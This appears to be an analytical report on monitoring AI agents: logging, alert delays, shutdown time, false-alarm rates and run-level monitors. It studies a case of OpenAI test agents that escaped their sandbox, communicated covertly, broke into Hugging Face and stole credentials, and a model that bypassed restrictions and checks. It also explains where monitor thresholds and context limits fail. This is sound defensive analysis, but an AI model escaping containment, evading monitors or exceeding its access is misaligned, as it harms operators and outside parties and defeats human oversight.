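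The harness has to number records before they enter any queue or sampler. Otherwise a discarded record never receives a number, and the sequence looks complete. Only one program should write to each log, or two records may share a number. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which a single process writes every record with a number and a millisecond timestamp. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares two ways to enforce a single writer. A lock file is simple, but it can remain after a harness crashes, and two successors may then compete to take it over. A lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, avoids stale locks but requires a check at every write.

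Heartbeats may continue after the agent's main loop has frozen if a separate thread of the harness sends them. They can also reveal a failure too late. With a heartbeat every ten seconds and an alarm after three misses, a failure takes about 30 seconds to show, which is longer than the 21 seconds available in the invoice run. A shorter interval would catch the failure sooner but cause more false alarms when the network is slow.

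### Clock differences and duplicates

Sequence numbers also help when clocks disagree. The harness, the order database and the bank each use their own clock. If the bank's clock is 30 seconds slow, it dates the Brandt Inks payment 09:14:22, nine seconds before the order change that preceded it. A monitor looking for payments that closely follow order changes would miss it. Within one harness, the numbers show the correct sequence of events regardless of the clocks, but they don't help with the bank's records unless the harness sends a number with each request.

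Late records can also cause monitoring errors. When the link recovers, a collector may deliver 20 minutes of activity in a few seconds. If the monitor uses arrival time, it may calculate an impossibly high rate of activity. If it checks only events dated within the last five minutes, it may skip most of the backlog. If the log store keeps both the event time and the arrival time, the monitor can calculate how late each record was.

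The link can also deliver a record twice. If the network fails after the store has accepted a batch but before its acknowledgement arrives, the sender receives no confirmation and will typically send the batch again. OpenTelemetry's protocol deliberately allows these duplicates as a lesser harm than loss. However, an accountant may mistake two records of a £4,860 payment for two payments. Each span has an identifier, so the store can detect two copies of the same span and keep one. Two payment spans with different identifiers are more serious, since the agent may have paid twice.

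### Actions in doubt after a crash

If the harness writes its record only after a tool returns, a crash during a tool call, such as a payment, may leave no record of the call. The harness can prevent this by safely storing an intent record, which states what it is about to do, before it acts. Databases have long used the same method, called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) explains that the database logs a description of each transaction before it changes the stored data.

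For the payment to Brandt Inks, the sequence would be:

1. The harness stores the intent: pay Brandt Inks £4,860 for invoice 1042, request number 1042-1.
2. It sends the request to the bank.
3. The bank makes the payment and replies.
4. The harness stores the reply.

If the harness crashes before it has stored the intent, it has not paid. If it crashes after storing the reply, the log contains the outcome. If it crashes between those two points, the log contains an intent without an outcome. The request may never have left the machine, or the bank may have paid before the harness could store the reply. Better harness software cannot remove this uncertainty, because the payment and the record of its result are separate operations. *L3M* acknowledges the same limit in its own design.

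There are three common ways to resolve the doubt. The harness can ask the bank whether request 1042-1 went through, or a person can decide. The harness can also repeat the request under the same number, if the bank recognises repeats and returns the original result instead of paying again. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) cites RIFL, a design for storage systems that records each request's identity and result, as an example of this last method.

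*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* combines these approaches. After a crash, its harness either gives the model a stand-in result that marks the outcome as unknown, with an instruction to check before repeating the call, or stops until a person resolves the matter. The paper lists this behaviour as tested, but the harness hands each record to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so a record should survive a crash of the harness but could be lost in a power cut. According to the paper, a call that never started also appears as "outcome unknown" after a crash, which is cautious but leads to some unnecessary checking.

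Checking whether an action completed can mislead an agent. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies duplicate effects caused by agents. In its test tasks, some services accept a request key that makes repeats safe, while others offer only eventual verification, so a completed action may not show up at once. Email is in the second group and is also irreversible. An agent that looks for a sent email too soon may find nothing and send it again. Finding the action confirms that it completed, but finding nothing may only mean that the agent should wait. The test also requires each agent to finish by listing every operation whose outcome it is unsure of. A bookkeeper would learn more from such a list than from a summary like "Two invoices reconciled, one paid".

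A database recovers from a crash by redoing or reversing logged transactions, but this method does not carry over directly to agents. *LogAct* gives two reasons: an agent's actions can be arbitrary code with no predefined way to undo them, and the model chooses each step during the run, so it may choose differently the second time. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids repeating completed steps when it rebuilds a run by returning the recorded model responses and tool results without calling the model or the tools, so a recorded payment does not go out twice. This does not help when a payment may have gone out but no result was recorded.

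### Monitors that depend on what they watch

An alarm for missing heartbeats cannot go off if it runs on the agent's own machine and that machine fails. The same weakness can affect any part of the path from the agent to the overseer, including the controls for stopping the agent. It also appeared in an OpenAI outage that did not involve agents.

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service intended to make the company's systems more reliable. The service collected measurements from Kubernetes, the software that manages OpenAI's clusters of computers. The service's configuration caused every machine in a cluster to make resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane, which administers the cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines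 did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

Programs already running should have been able to continue without the control plane, but they needed DNS, the directory services use to find one another, and DNS depended on the control plane. Stored copies of the directory kept the programs working for about 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the rollout continued. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster and found nothing wrong.

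The alerts reached engineers at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But to remove the telemetry service, they needed the control plane that it had overloaded. They had to shrink clusters, block new requests and add capacity to regain access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the engineers identified the cause, and the last at 7:38. In terms of the eight links, the failure came after the engineers understood the problem, when they could not carry out their decision on the system. A stop command for an agent could fail in the same way if it travels through a cluster manager that the agent has overloaded.

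A backup monitor also helps less if it shares a dependency with the first. If two monitors independently miss 1% of dangerous actions each, both will miss 0.01% of those actions. If both rely on a network link that is down 0.5% of the time, both will miss at least 0.5%, fifty times as many. In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asks for several independent, overlapping controls for each security objective and warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

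A part shared by an agent and its monitor is a greater risk when the monitor needs it but the agent can do without it, as with the login service for the log store. If both rely on the same model provider and it fails, both stop, apart from any scripts the agent has left running. A firm can look for the riskier cases by listing what the monitor and the stop command need, including machines, disks, networks, directories and logins, and asking whether the agent could continue without each item.

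Lists can be incomplete, as OpenAI's experience with DNS shows, so a firm also has to test. After the outage, OpenAI said it would run its systems without the control plane, deliberately introduce bad changes, and give engineers an emergency route into the control plane. The printing firm could run a smaller test by giving its agent a harmless task, disconnecting the collector for ten minutes, and checking whether anyone receives an alert and can still stop the run.

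## Alerts that come, or are understood, too late

Even when every record arrives, the people who could stop the agent may read it too late or not see what it means. The delays along the eight links add up to *D*, the time between an action and an effective stop, which is easier to measure in four parts:

*D* = detection + triage + decision + shutdown

- Detection time runs from the action to the first alert that reaches a person, so it covers the first six links of the path.
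- Triage time runs from that alert until someone understands what happened.
- Decision time runs until someone with the authority to stop the agent orders a stop.
- Shutdown time runs until the last affected process has ended and any access the agent gained no longer works.

The agent keeps working during the delay before a stop takes effect. If it takes *r* actions an hour and the delay lasts *D* hours, it takes *N* = *r* × *D* actions in that time.

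Suppose an alert about the altered order reaches the printing firm's bookkeeper after one minute. She needs five minutes to find out what order 78 was and ten more to reach the owner, the only person allowed to halt the agent. Shutting it down takes another minute. *D* is therefore 17 minutes, during which an agent that takes ten steps a minute completes 170. Letting the bookkeeper halt the agent herself would save ten minutes, whereas a faster log store would save less than one. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee describes a similar recommendation from a post-mortem he co-wrote on the Hugging Face intrusion, that firms name an owner for each agent and authorise its shutdown in advance.

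### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, its staff noticed related problems three times before the intrusion began.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service for installing software, asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, so the failure was in alerting, the sixth link.

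On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The response failed at the seventh link, judgement, after the first six had worked. The responders also missed that agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before, which OpenAI did not discover for nine days.

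OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that people expect a hacking test to set off security alerts, so tracing the alert to the test may have seemed a sufficient explanation. But OpenAI's own network was not among the targets the test gave the agents.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought down the shared service. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI learned of the compromise because the service broke, rather than because a monitor had recognised what the agents were doing. The response was quick but treated the event as a security flaw in one service. The leaders in charge missed the significance of agents communicating with one another, which was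 a failure of interpretation, the fifth link.

Resuming cyber evaluations on 7 July was a second failure of judgement, because the fixes closed only the routes that responders knew about and did not change the agents' behaviour. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

No OpenAI alert led anyone to discover the intrusion while it was under way. The company's chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover research workloads, so it missed the reasoning in which agents discussed their plans. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They began running their own commands there that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had administrator access across several clusters.

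Hugging Face also had warnings. It used a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company did not raise the severity of those alerts as it should have while the attack was running. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* likewise reports that the system detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention. This was another failure of alerting, the sixth link. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak, and later changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

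On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff had already dealt with a port sweep, a message board and a compromised service, all connected with a hacking test, but nobody linked these events to the announcement. This was another failure of interpretation, although Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

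The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared service. This activity was part of an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, so judgement and stopping, the seventh and eighth links, worked, but slowly. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and created a new administrator account. They also solved one of the test's tasks as intended, three minutes before the shutdown began.

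OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, after it and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. It blocked ExploitGym entirely that day. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. If the shutdown is counted as complete only when that last version stopped, it took more than a week.

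OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing for any of the delays, but a firm that measures its response times only on weekday afternoons will underestimate them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, writes that OpenAI knew its agents were behaving in a rogue way and let the evaluations continue. OpenAI's own account largely supports this claim for 27 June, but it does not show that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. MeriTalk notes that the independent investigation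 by METR and Redwood Research did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Internal incident logs might show what staff knew. Members of the House of Representatives asked for them by 24 August, and OpenAI handed over only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

### How much agents can do in an hour

OpenAI has since set targets for parts of this delay. Its chain-of-thought monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

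The intrusion gives a rough idea of how much agents could do in those two half-hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. The daily count varied widely, from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze.

| Rate | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours 34 minutes, as on 19 July |
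|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July: 47 an hour | 24 | 47 | 260 |
| Average: 163 an hour | 82 | 163 | 910 |
| 11 July: 320 an hour | 160 | 320 | 1,780 |
| The printing firm's agent: 600 an hour | 300 | 600 | 3,340 |

The first three rows are lower bounds, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, mainly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine. These rows also cover many agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 took part and that they joined gradually. The printing firm's single agent has a higher rate than all of them together, which suggests that either many of their actions are missing from the count or they spent much of their time on other things.

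The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the 17,600 failed, as Hugging Face told Fortune (2026), but a few mattered a great deal. Twenty-six minutes after the first leak on 11 July, working Hugging Face credentials were on the message board, where other agents could pick them up. If the leak had set off the first alert, OpenAI could have met its 30-minute notification target and still been too late to keep the credentials off the board.

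*D* also includes time outside that hour. The first half-hour starts when worrying activity surfaces rather than when the agent acts, and neither target includes the time needed to shut everything down. Even so, the second target is a large improvement on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stopped run.

The more important change may be the rule about what to do when in doubt. Pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* is the cost of a pause. If *H* is 100 times *C*, staff should pause whenever *p* exceeds 1%. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm, and the new rule would have required them to pause the run if it covers such alerts. It may not, because OpenAI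 describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and this alert came from a security tool.

### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which means before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the public internet for more than two days, had set up their second message board and had taken control of an outside company's customer account on a cloud service. A monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to flag, particularly as OpenAI says the models were very explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the test's graders.

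OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate, and the claim means little without one. A monitor that paged staff about every run would also have paged them more than a day before the breach.

Suppose a company's monitor reads 100,000 runs a day, ten of which contain something dangerous, and catches 95% of those ten. The false-alarm rate then decides whether anyone can use it:

| Share of harmless runs flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Staff time at 30 minutes per alarm |
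|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 505 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | About 55 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 or 10 | About 10 hours |

At 1%, the company would need 63 people working eight-hour shifts just to answer alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. These figures are invented, but the problem arises wherever dangerous runs are rare. Under OpenAI's rule, false alarms that staff cannot quickly rule out also interrupt research, which gives researchers a reason to ask for a higher threshold, but a higher threshold might have missed the agents on 8 July.

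The claim also rests on hindsight, so a better test would be to run the monitor, at its current threshold, on several weeks of ordinary research that its designers had not examined, and publish how many pages it sent and how many planted problems it missed.

Even a perfect alert would have fixed only links five and six in the chain. On 27 June, an alert had reached people who investigated it correctly up to a point, but the run continued.

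### When alerts outnumber their readers

Too many alerts lengthen *D* even if each one arrives immediately. Suppose every action in the intrusion had raised an alert, at 163 an hour, and the person on duty needed two minutes for each. That person could clear 30 an hour, so the queue would grow by 133 an hour. After three hours, a new alert would have about 400 others ahead of it and would wait more than 13 hours.

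Firms usually set an alert threshold and ignore everything below it. An agent that tries many ways in can stay below the threshold each time. Lee writes on the SANS site that the agents' early scouting consisted of low-confidence probes, none of which justified escalation on its own. Kaspersky, which sells security software, says that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts of one kind over several days without anyone reacting. It recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps.

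Suppose a monitor alerts staff at a score of 70, and each blocked request scores 5. If the monitor scores each request separately, even five hundred blocked requests would not trigger an alert. If it instead adds up the scores for each hour, the fourteenth request triggers one, after about five minutes at 163 requests an hour. An agent that made 13 attempts an hour would still go undetected. A harmless program with an expired password could also trigger an alert by causing hundreds of failed logins.

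Another remedy is to plant decoys that no legitimate program should touch, such as fake credentials. Lee recommends them because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones, and any use of them is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI is adding such decoys to its research environment. They produce few false alarms, but only if staff and their ordinary software leave them alone, and they don't detect an agent that does damage with the access it already has.

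A language model can also sort alerts before people see them. Hugging Face's model did this and found the connection, but the delay persisted because the finding did not reach anyone with enough urgency. When Hugging Face then sent the attack records to commercial AI models for triage, their safety filters blocked the requests, and it had to switch to a model on its own machines. A firm that relies on a model for triage should check in advance that the model will accept attack records.

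### Review before an action and after it

Review after an action can prevent harm only when *D* is shorter than *T*, the time left before the harm is irreversible. Some actions, such as a bank payment that nobody can recall, have a *T* of zero. No alert can be fast enough for these, so someone has to check them before they happen.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode that works this way. When the agent requests a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second model reviews it, and the system then asks the user for confirmation or blocks the call if it looks risky. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. As with the claim about paging, OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have held up.

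Reviewing every call before it runs is slow. A reviewing model that takes three seconds per call adds more than four hours to a run of 5,000 calls. If only 2% of the calls need review, the model adds five minutes. A person who takes two minutes to review each of those 100 calls adds three hours and 20 minutes, and much more if requests arrive overnight when no one is available to review them.

When reviewers can't keep up, an agent whose actions are reviewed afterwards continues working, and unexamined actions accumulate. Requiring approval before the agent acts delays the work, but it is safer as long as the reviewer really reads the requests. A bookkeeper who has approved 99 routine payments may approve the hundredth without looking, in which case the payment has been delayed and still not examined.

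Advance review also does not cover everything that follows from an approved call. A reviewer who lets an agent start a background script approves all 500 of its uploads in one decision. Only a check during or after the uploads can detect when they go wrong.

### Matching the check to the stakes

The usual way to limit these burdens is to keep the strictest checks for the actions that matter most. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, offers three criteria: how serious a failure would be (stakes), how easily someone could undo it (reversibility), and what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions (affordances). The report recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure.

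For the printing firm, the criteria might lead to these rules:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | *T* in the invoice run | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | No direct harm | Record it |
| Change order 78 | Yes, if the database keeps old versions | 21 seconds, until the payment | Review afterwards, if payments wait |
| Pay Brandt Inks £4,860 | Only if Brandt Inks returns the money | Zero | Review beforehand |

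The rules affect one another. If the firm holds every payment for four hours, *T* for the altered order rises from 21 seconds to about four hours, which gives the bookkeeper time to notice the change. Suppliers will rarely object to the wait, so this may be the firm's least disruptive safeguard.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and that market and policy incentives may not favour adoption. Srikumar, the report's lead author, has since responded on cost that in cybersecurity, monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built beforehand. "Always" is too strong, since many systems never suffer a serious breach. The argument is stronger for high-stakes actions, where one failure can cost more than years of monitoring.

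A harder objection is that someone has to judge the stakes in advance. Srikumar objects to relying on limits because they depend on predicting failures, and ranking actions by stakes has the same problem. The framework lists work in a sandbox or test environment as reversible, so by that criterion ExploitGym would have needed less monitoring. The other two criteria would have called for more, because its agents scored high on affordances and their tasks involved attacking software. Still, the reversible label would have been correct only while the sandbox contained the agents, which it stopped doing on 8 July.

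A firm can partly guard against this by increasing monitoring as soon as it sees any sign that a boundary has failed. The first outside connection from a supposedly isolated run is a good trigger, because such a run should make none. In July, that connection came 76 hours before the first leak at Hugging Face. Detecting it would still have taken some care, since the agents connected through a service that had legitimate reasons to contact the internet.

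## Complete logs in which every step looks acceptable

A firm can record every action, deliver every record on time, check each one, and still miss the harm. This happens when every step passes its check but the steps together produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this safety drift. The standard example in their paper, *SafetyDrift*, is an agent that leaks data through a series of ordinary office tasks: it reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

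Suppose the printing firm asks its agent to free space on the office server. The agent is allowed to delete any file that has an identical copy elsewhere, and any backup more than 90 days old.

| Step | Action | Why the check passes | Copies of the 2024 artwork left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the largest folders on the server | Reading is allowed | 2 |
| 2 | Compare the 2024 artwork with its backup | Reading is allowed | 2 |
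| 3 | Delete the artwork from the server | An identical copy exists | 1 |
| 4 | List backups more than 90 days old | Reading is allowed | 1 |
| 5 | Delete those backups, including the artwork | They are old enough | 0 |

The log is complete and the agent broke no rule, but the firm has lost a year of customers' artwork because step 3 left the backup as the only copy and step 5 removed it.

Step-level monitoring evaluates each action separately, while run-level monitoring evaluates it in light of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent had skipped step 3, running the same command on the same files at step 5 would have been harmless. A check that looks only at step 5 cannot distinguish the two cases, so it either blocks a routine clean-up or allows the loss.

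A better rule, one that counted the remaining copies before every deletion, would have stopped step 5. It wouldn't have needed any information about step 3, because the server's current state shows how many copies are left. A similar check wouldn't work for the leaked summary, because nothing in the mailbox shows which files the agent read earlier. The firm would also have to think of each such rule in advance.

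### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that during limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

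Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model made one despite restrictions on outside access. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

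In another case, the model bypassed a check on single actions and said so openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so anyone reading the run would have known.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures and trained the model to improve its poor recall of instructions over long runs. It also gave users a better view of each session and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

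An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents also reviewed whole interactions, but only after they ended, within 30 minutes of completion according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If an interaction lasted three days and went wrong in the second hour, the review would come about 70 hours late. A monitor that can interrupt the run avoids that delay, but the person it alerts still has to make a good decision. Leaving that decision to the user is convenient, but the user wants the task finished and may be too quick to dismiss a pause as a false alarm.

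### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and that it judged all the misses low in severity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI does not report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of environments. Even if the set had contained 20 serious actions and the monitor had caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also notes that the model may not attempt the same misaligned action in each replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments differ from the originals. If an action does not recur, nobody can tell whether the monitor would have caught it. The test also benefits from hindsight,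 as does OpenAI's claim about catching the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company designed the safeguards after seeing such failures.

OpenAI also decided what counted as severe. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out first. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. Both had little effect, but a monitor that misses a dangerous command that fails would presumably also miss one that succeeds. An outside reviewer might have graded these cases by what the model attempted.

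OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the monitor works, since OpenAI's count might not include circumventions that the monitor missed.

### Comparing monitors with and without memory

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated office and technical tasks, producing 357 runs. They also built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses these to assign one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

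They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to each other level in one step. These probabilities form a matrix **P**. The chance that a run now at level *i* reaches a violation within *h* steps is the entry of **P**ʰ in row *i* and the "violated" column. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each type of task and intervenes when this chance passes a threshold. The chance of a violation within five steps was 85% for a communication task at the second-lowest level, but stayed below 5% at every level for system administration.

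They tested the monitor on the other 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 38 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step alone | 20 | 13 |
| The same model, also shown the three latest actions | 22 | 16 |
| Monitor that remembers the run's risk level | 36 | 4 |

Most of the advantage of the monitor with memory may come from information about the type of task, which would weaken the case for run-level monitoring. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained violations, compared with six of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The monitor with memory caught 95% and wrongly flagged 12%.

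The labels also favour the run-level monitor, because fixed rules labelled about 85% of the steps and the monitor uses the same rules to track risk. Those rules could not check whether the agent had removed the private data from an email before sending it, so some of the step-level judge's apparent misses may have been correct decisions. The deleted artwork is better evidence for run-level monitoring than these scores, because no check of step 5 alone can give the right answer in that case. How much run-level monitoring helps in practice remains poorly measured.

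### Fitting a long run into a monitor

The 5,000-step run from the storage example contains five million tokens of distinct text, so a monitor with a 200,000-token context window would have to read it in 25 pieces. Two related steps at random points in the run would land in the same piece only about 4% of the time. Related steps are often close together, which improves the odds, but some dangerous combinations involve steps that are far apart.

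A model with a large enough context window could reread the whole run after every step, processing about 12.5 billion tokens in total. Rereading it every 100 steps would take about 128 million tokens, but the agent could take up to 100 steps between checks. Software can avoid some of this processing by reusing earlier computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all tool use by customers' GPT-6 Astra agents.

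Text that fits in the monitor's context window can still be too long for it to judge well. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites research in which longer inputs made models perform worse even when they could find the relevant passage. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When given the information they needed to judge a session, two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, so a firm has to test its own monitor on runs as long as its agents' runs. Even the longest sessions in the study were far shorter than a run of 5,000 steps.

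Summaries are the usual way to shorten the text. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the error that made a run fail, divides long runs into segments and gives a model a summary of each, along with the full text of the steps it suspects. This works only if the right step is among them. For the server clean-up, a summary might read "removed duplicate artwork" for one segment and "deleted expired backups" for another. Both are accurate, but neither shows that the two deletions involved the same files.

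Research on agents suggests that the kind of summary matters. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing state over 100 turns. With the full history, their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, and no monitor in the study gave a reliable early warning. A verified summary of the current state preserved their accuracy. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' success fell more steeply with the number of steps when their context was compressed. The results may differ because a verified summary keeps the facts a task depends on, while general compression may discard them.

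Both studies tested models doing a task rather than monitors watching one, so the result may not apply to monitors. Still, a monitor for the printing firm could keep a short table of facts beside the log, such as how many copies of each archive remain and which confidential files the agent has opened. Ordinary software could update the table after each step with very little computation. After step 3, the table would have shown that only one copy remained, no matter how many steps followed. Someone has to choose which facts to track, so the table cannot replace a monitor that reads the log for problems nobody listed.

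### Errors that surface long after their cause

Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can instead fail silently and go on to produce a wrong or unsafe result (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, call the gap between an error and its effects "temporal displacement". In their example, an out-of-date memory at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

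For the printing firm, the memory might be Harlow Paper's bank details, which the agent saved in the spring, before the supplier changed banks in the summer. The agent retrieves the old details at step 3, pays £1,200 into the old account at step 15, and at step 18 finds an email from the supplier asking where the money is. Every tool call succeeds. A monitor that reads only the ten latest steps covers steps 6 to 15 when the payment goes out and steps 9 to 18 when the complaint appears. Neither range includes step 3, where the agent retrieved the old details.

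*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, from the final symptom, which is the point where the failure becomes observable. In an example from *DeFA*, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another makes a mistake in comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears in the answer at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, but someone who reads only the answer finds the problem at step 19.

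*StepSafe* (2026) identifies two other points that a monitor needs to prevent harm: the step where the risk first becomes visible (*v*) and the last step at which intervening still helps (*l*). The monitor can prevent the harm only when *v* ≤ *l*. In the server clean-up, the risk is visible once step 3 is complete, and the last chance to intervene comes just before step 5. In the Harlow Paper run, *v* is 18 and *l* is 15, so even a perfect reader of the log would see the risk too late to prevent the harm.

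A better record can move *v* earlier. If the agent dates each memory when saving it, a monitor can flag six-month-old bank details at step 3 and hold the payment until someone confirms them. Steinder and Franke recommend tracing every output to the memories behind it, including how old those memories were. Their paper is a design proposal and does not measure how many failures this would prevent. Old details are usually correct, so a firm that questions all of them will mostly delay valid payments.

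### The chain of thought as one more record

The agent's written reasoning can show why it acted, which its tool calls do not. Before it deleted the artwork's backup, the agent might have written that the files were past their 90-day limit, or that this was the last copy but the policy allowed deletion anyway. The command and its result are the same in both cases. The first explanation suggests the agent overlooked that this was the last copy, while the second shows it had identified the loss to the firm and deleted the files anyway.

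OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Across its standard tests, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only actions. Actions alone were often enough to identify highly destructive behaviour. They were less useful for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test, because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake.

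When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write less reasoning, and the reasoning it does write more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. At the longest reasoning lengths, the difference mostly disappears, though not in every test.

Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

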